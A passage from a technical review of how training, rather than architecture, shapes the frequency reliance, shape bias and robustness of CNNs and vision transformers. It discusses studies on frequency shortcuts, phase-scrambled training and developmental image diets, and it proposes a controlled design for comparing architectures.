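| SwAV, trained without labels | 75.3 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix augmentations | 75.8 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| PRIME augmentations | 76.9 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
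| Stylized images only | 60.2 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Strong adversarial training | 54.5 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.00 |

The SwAV network and the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix differ by only half a percentage point in ordinary accuracy, but on low-pass images the SwAV network kept 43% of its accuracy and the other kept 84%. They have the same layers and kernel sizes, so the difference must come from training. This is a problem for any comparison of a single CNN with a single transformer, because training alone can produce a large gap on filtered photographs.

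Low- and high-frequency bias are also not opposite ends of one scale, although networks are commonly described as leaning one way or the other. The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix did better than the original on both low-pass and high-pass images, and across all 48 networks the two biases had no significant correlation. However, the high-frequency scores are low throughout, possibly in part because high-pass images have so little contrast.

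Shape bias and low-frequency bias tended to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.66. But the network trained only on stylized images had the highest shape bias in the table and less low-frequency bias than the original network. This is consistent with its sensitivity to blur in the tests by Geirhos and colleagues.

Gavrikov and Keuper mainly asked whether any of these biases predicts how well a network generalizes. They tested the networks on ordinary photographs, corrupted or unusually difficult photographs, artistic renditions such as sketches, and adversarial images. They also measured the critical band, the range of frequencies in which noise disrupts recognition. The table gives the rank correlations across all 48 networks, with a dash for those that were not significant.

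| Property | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted or difficult photographs | Renditions | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | −0.76 | −0.53 | – | 0.47 |
| Low-frequency bias | – | – | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| High-frequency bias | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| Width of the critical band | −0.72 | −0.76 | −0.31 | 0.49 |

No property correlated with better results on all four kinds of test. High-frequency bias came closest, but results levelled off or got worse beyond a small amount of it. Some correlations also differed between adversarially trained networks and the rest. For instance, high-frequency bias correlated with better adversarial robustness among networks without adversarial training (correlation 0.53). The results do not support the idea that making a network rely more on low frequencies improves it in general.

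Even one training setting may matter. Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The high-frequency energy of the kernels grew to about 5.5 times its initial value without the penalty and 2.4 times with it. Lu concludes that weight decay acts as a low-pass filter, but this measure isn't enough to show that because it doesn't compare high frequencies with low ones. Halving every weight in a kernel cuts its high-frequency energy to a quarter without changing which frequencies the kernel favours. Lu's tests on degraded images are better evidence, because the network with weight decay was over 6 points more accurate when the images lost fine detail, although it was more vulnerable to random noise.

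### Low-frequency shortcuts in texture tasks

The kind of image also affects which frequencies a network uses. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* examines tasks whose classes have no characteristic outline, such as recognizing fabrics, ground surfaces and types of tissue under a microscope. A fabric's weave is a fine pattern that repeats across the image, so if CNNs had a fixed preference for high frequencies, they should use it readily.

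The researchers used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that builds an image from waves with whole numbers of half-cycles. The waves are arranged in a square grid, with the lowest-frequency wave in the top-left corner. The researchers called each diagonal of the grid, counted from that corner, one "frequency component".

In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on ordinary images, removed a single component from the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell. In another, they removed the lowest components from both the training and test images and trained a new network from scratch for each number of components removed. Each new network was therefore tested on images filtered in the same way as its training images.

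ResNet-50 relied most on a few of the lowest-frequency components in all the texture tasks. When the researchers retrained it without those components, its accuracy rose by up to 10%, so the network had relied on coarse information even though finer information could have produced better results. The first result alone would be weak evidence of this, since the lowest-frequency components hold most of an image's energy.

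For ground surfaces, most of this coarse information was the average colour, which is the first component. Over six settings of the standard optimizer, mean accuracy was 69.0% on ordinary images, 76.0% without the first component and 76.8% without the first four, so about nine tenths of the improvement came from removing the average colour. Fabrics required removing more components. ResNet-50 did best without the first 17, which extend to 8 cycles per image but contain only 0.3% of the waves.

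The study uses earlier theory to explain why a network would rely on the weaker cue. Suppose that average colour quickly lets a network assign a probability of 0.9 to the correct one of two classes. With the usual loss, the training signal from an image is proportional to one minus this probability, so it falls to a fifth of its initial value as the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. This leaves less signal for learning the weave, even if the weave would work better on new images.

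Networks that depend on such a shortcut fail when it changes. Mild artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, reduced accuracy on the texture tasks by up to 70%, and training without the lowest frequencies improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. Mild blur had little effect on the ordinary networks, as would be expected if they barely used fine detail. The shortcut also occurred with photographs of everyday objects. When the test photographs had a different kind of background from the training photographs, removing low frequencies raised ResNet-50's accuracy by up to 8%.

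On CIFAR-10, the same ResNet-50 design used the lower half of the spectrum more evenly, and removing the lowest components improved performance by only 0.6%. The frequencies ResNet-50 uses therefore depend on its training images and labels, which contradicts the idea that it has a fixed preference for high frequencies. The results also show that texture and high frequency are not interchangeable, since the networks relied mostly on low frequencies in tasks chosen because texture defines the classes.

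MobileNet-V3, a small CNN, and two small ViTs also relied heavily on the lowest frequencies. Removing these frequencies improved accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of network and task. Both exceptions were ViTs classifying fabrics. On that task, ResNet-50 shifted to higher frequencies as soon as the researchers removed one component, while ViT-Small kept depending on the lowest remaining frequencies. The researchers conclude that ViTs have a stronger bias towards low frequencies than CNNs. This agrees with the common view as a relative claim, but they trained the CNNs and ViTs with different optimizers and for different numbers of epochs, which may explain some of the contrast.

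Pretrained transformers also differed from one another. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the fixed features of three ViTs to recognize ground surfaces. Removing the lowest-frequency components raised DINOv2's accuracy by up to 1.5%, initially made little difference to DINOv3 and sharply reduced CLIP's accuracy. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, and the researchers suggest that captions encourage CLIP to learn broad descriptions. However, patch size could also contribute, since CLIP's patches were 32 pixels wide and DINOv2's were 14.

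*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar ranking when it removed frequencies below 32 cycles per image. Averaged over 11 datasets, linear classifiers kept 65% of their normal accuracy with DINOv3's features, 60% with DINOv2's, 54% with SigLIP's and 49% with CLIP's. SigLIP, like CLIP, learns from images and text. The classifiers were trained on filtered images, so these figures measure how much useful fine detail the features retain, not how much the models rely on it in ordinary photographs.

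ImageNet also contains frequency shortcuts. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, found that CNNs and transformers rely on specific frequency patterns, most of which correspond to textures. These shortcuts can work well on new test sets that preserve texture, but they hurt performance on artistic renditions. A network can therefore seem robust only because the test images still contain the patterns it relies on.

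### Training networks to use chosen frequencies

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, steered CNNs towards particular frequencies. They started with networks whose features they had trained to resemble activity in the human visual cortex. These brain-guided networks resisted adversarial perturbations better than ordinary ones, and they wanted to know whether a change in frequency reliance was the reason.

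They inferred which frequencies each network relied on from the spectrum of the perturbations that fooled it. Across the brain-guided networks and their controls, robustness rose with the share of perturbation energy between 28 and 56 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.98), the band that Subramanian and colleagues found people use to recognize objects. Robustness also rose with the share below 3.5 cycles per image (0.87) and fell with the share above 56 (−0.81).

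To test whether these frequencies cause the robustness, Shao and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on 50 ImageNet classes and altered 30% or 50% of the training images. They preserved the phases in a chosen band and scrambled the others. For a wave with original phase $\phi$ and random phase $\phi_r$, the new phase is the angle of

$$M e^{i\phi}+(1-M)e^{i\phi_r}$$

where $M$ is 1 at frequencies they wanted to preserve and 0 at those they wanted to scramble completely. The amplitudes stay the same, so the altered images have the normal amount of energy at every frequency, but only the chosen band contains useful structure. The test images were ordinary photographs, and each version of the training had five runs with different random seeds.

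The training shifted the networks' frequency reliance as intended. But steering them towards the band people use made them less robust, and using more altered images reduced robustness further. Steering them towards low frequencies improved robustness modestly at most, although it changed their frequency reliance much more than brain guidance had. Combining the two bands also reduced robustness. None of these changes made the networks' features nearly as similar to brain activity as brain guidance did.

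The strong correlations between robustness and frequency reliance in the brain-guided networks were therefore misleading about cause. Some other change in a network's features may both make it robust and change which frequencies it relies on. The experiment also confirms that training can shift a CNN's sensitivity towards different frequencies without changing its architecture. It doesn't show whether a transformer would respond the same way.

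A training method modelled on human development had much larger effects on shape bias. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) altered training images to imitate human vision from birth to age 25. Early in training, the images were blurred, nearly colourless and missing their weaker frequency components. They gradually became normal as the simulated age increased.

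A ResNet-50 with ordinary training on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the developmental training raised the shape bias to 0.70 and the accuracy to 65.0%. Another version reached a shape bias of 0.90, within the human range, but had lower accuracy. A balanced version also increased the shape bias of eight other architectures, including CNNs and ViTs.

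The improvement extended beyond the cue-conflict test to images in which the elements of a scene form an abstract shape. A developmentally trained ResNet-50 identified the shape in 36.2% of them, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 14.3% for one trained on stylized images, and 17.1% for the largest ViT in the comparison. In this test, changing a CNN's training in this way made more difference than choosing a ViT over a standard CNN.

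Blur was a minor part of the method. Simulating only the development of visual acuity, by blurring images, gave a shape bias of 0.41. Simulating only the development of contrast sensitivity gave 0.73, and simulating all three changes gave 0.85. These figures come from single training runs, but the gap between 0.41 and 0.73 is large.

Lu and colleagues simulate contrast sensitivity by removing every wave whose power (amplitude squared) is below a threshold:

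$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,1)}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave in the image, $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at age $t$ months, scaled from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The threshold falls with age, so the image keeps more waves.

The researchers present the result as evidence that contrast matters more than blur, but the two treatments overlap. Because power in photographs falls roughly as one over frequency squared, a threshold of 1/400 of the typical power at 1 cycle per image would remove typical waves above 20 cycles, much like a low-pass filter. But it would keep an unusually strong wave at 50 cycles, such as one from a striped shirt, which a blur would weaken. The result suggests that selecting strong structure works better than weakening all fine detail equally, not that high frequencies are irrelevant to shape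 bias.

A network's final preferences can depend on the order of its training images as well as their overall mix. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the order of the simulated ages, the network saw the same kinds of alteration but chose shape less often.

### Isolating the effect of architecture

A benchmark on microscope images shows how easily the effects of training can be mistaken for effects of architecture. In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*, Graemer and Di Caprio (2026) revisited a reported advantage of CNNs in recognizing cell types. They gave CNNs and transformers the same data splits, augmentations and evaluation, and trained each network with three random seeds.

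The best pretrained CNN, EfficientNet-B5, scored 91.35%, and the best transformer, a small ViT with 8-pixel patches, scored 91.27%. Without pretraining, EfficientNet-B5 scored 88.0% and ViT-B/16 scored 87.8%. Pretraining added about 3 points to either architecture, far more than the difference between them. Graemer and Di Caprio concluded that pretraining largely explained the reported CNN advantage. The small ViT was also 0.9 points more accurate with 8-pixel patches than with 16-pixel ones.

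The benchmark didn't measure frequency. Its pretrained networks also had different training objectives, although the study matched networks on whether they were pretrained. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) summarizes a similar finding by Conwell and colleagues, who compared networks with human brain activity. CNNs and ViTs with matched training predicted brain responses about equally well, while the objective and the training images had a greater influence than the architecture.

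To isolate the effect of architecture on frequency reliance, researchers would need to compare two networks with the same layout and size, one that combines information across positions by convolution and one that does so by attention. They would need to train both on the same images, with the same augmentations, objective and schedule, and repeat the training with several random seeds. They could then remove one frequency band at a time, using filters adjusted to distort the images equally, and compare how much accuracy each network loses. The networks should also be equally accurate on ordinary photographs, since Garity and colleagues found that frequency scores vary with accuracy.

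Some of these conditions conflict. A recipe designed for CNNs may leave a transformer poorly trained, so sharing a recipe can produce unequal accuracy, while tuning a separate recipe for each architecture makes training a confounder again. A practical solution is to train both architectures with each of several recipes. An effect of architecture would be convincing if it had the same direction under every recipe and was larger than the variation between seeds.

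No study discussed here meets all these conditions. Hermann and colleagues replaced convolution with attention in one network and kept the training settings the same, but they used only local attention and measured shape bias, not frequency use. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* measured frequency use in networks of similar size (25.6 million parameters for ResNet-50 and 22 million for ViT-Small) and used three seeds, but the training recipes differed. Gavrikov and Keuper added several versions of ViT-B/16 to their ResNet-50s, but DINO was the only one of the five ViT training methods also used for any of the ResNet-50s.

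Bai and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison with their filtered photographs, because their ViT-B and ResNet-101 were trained with the same augmentations and had nearly the same accuracy. Their results fit the common view, but the two networks differ in size and overall layout. Heinert and colleagues tested ConvFormer and CAFormer, which share a layout, and found results that did not fit the common view.
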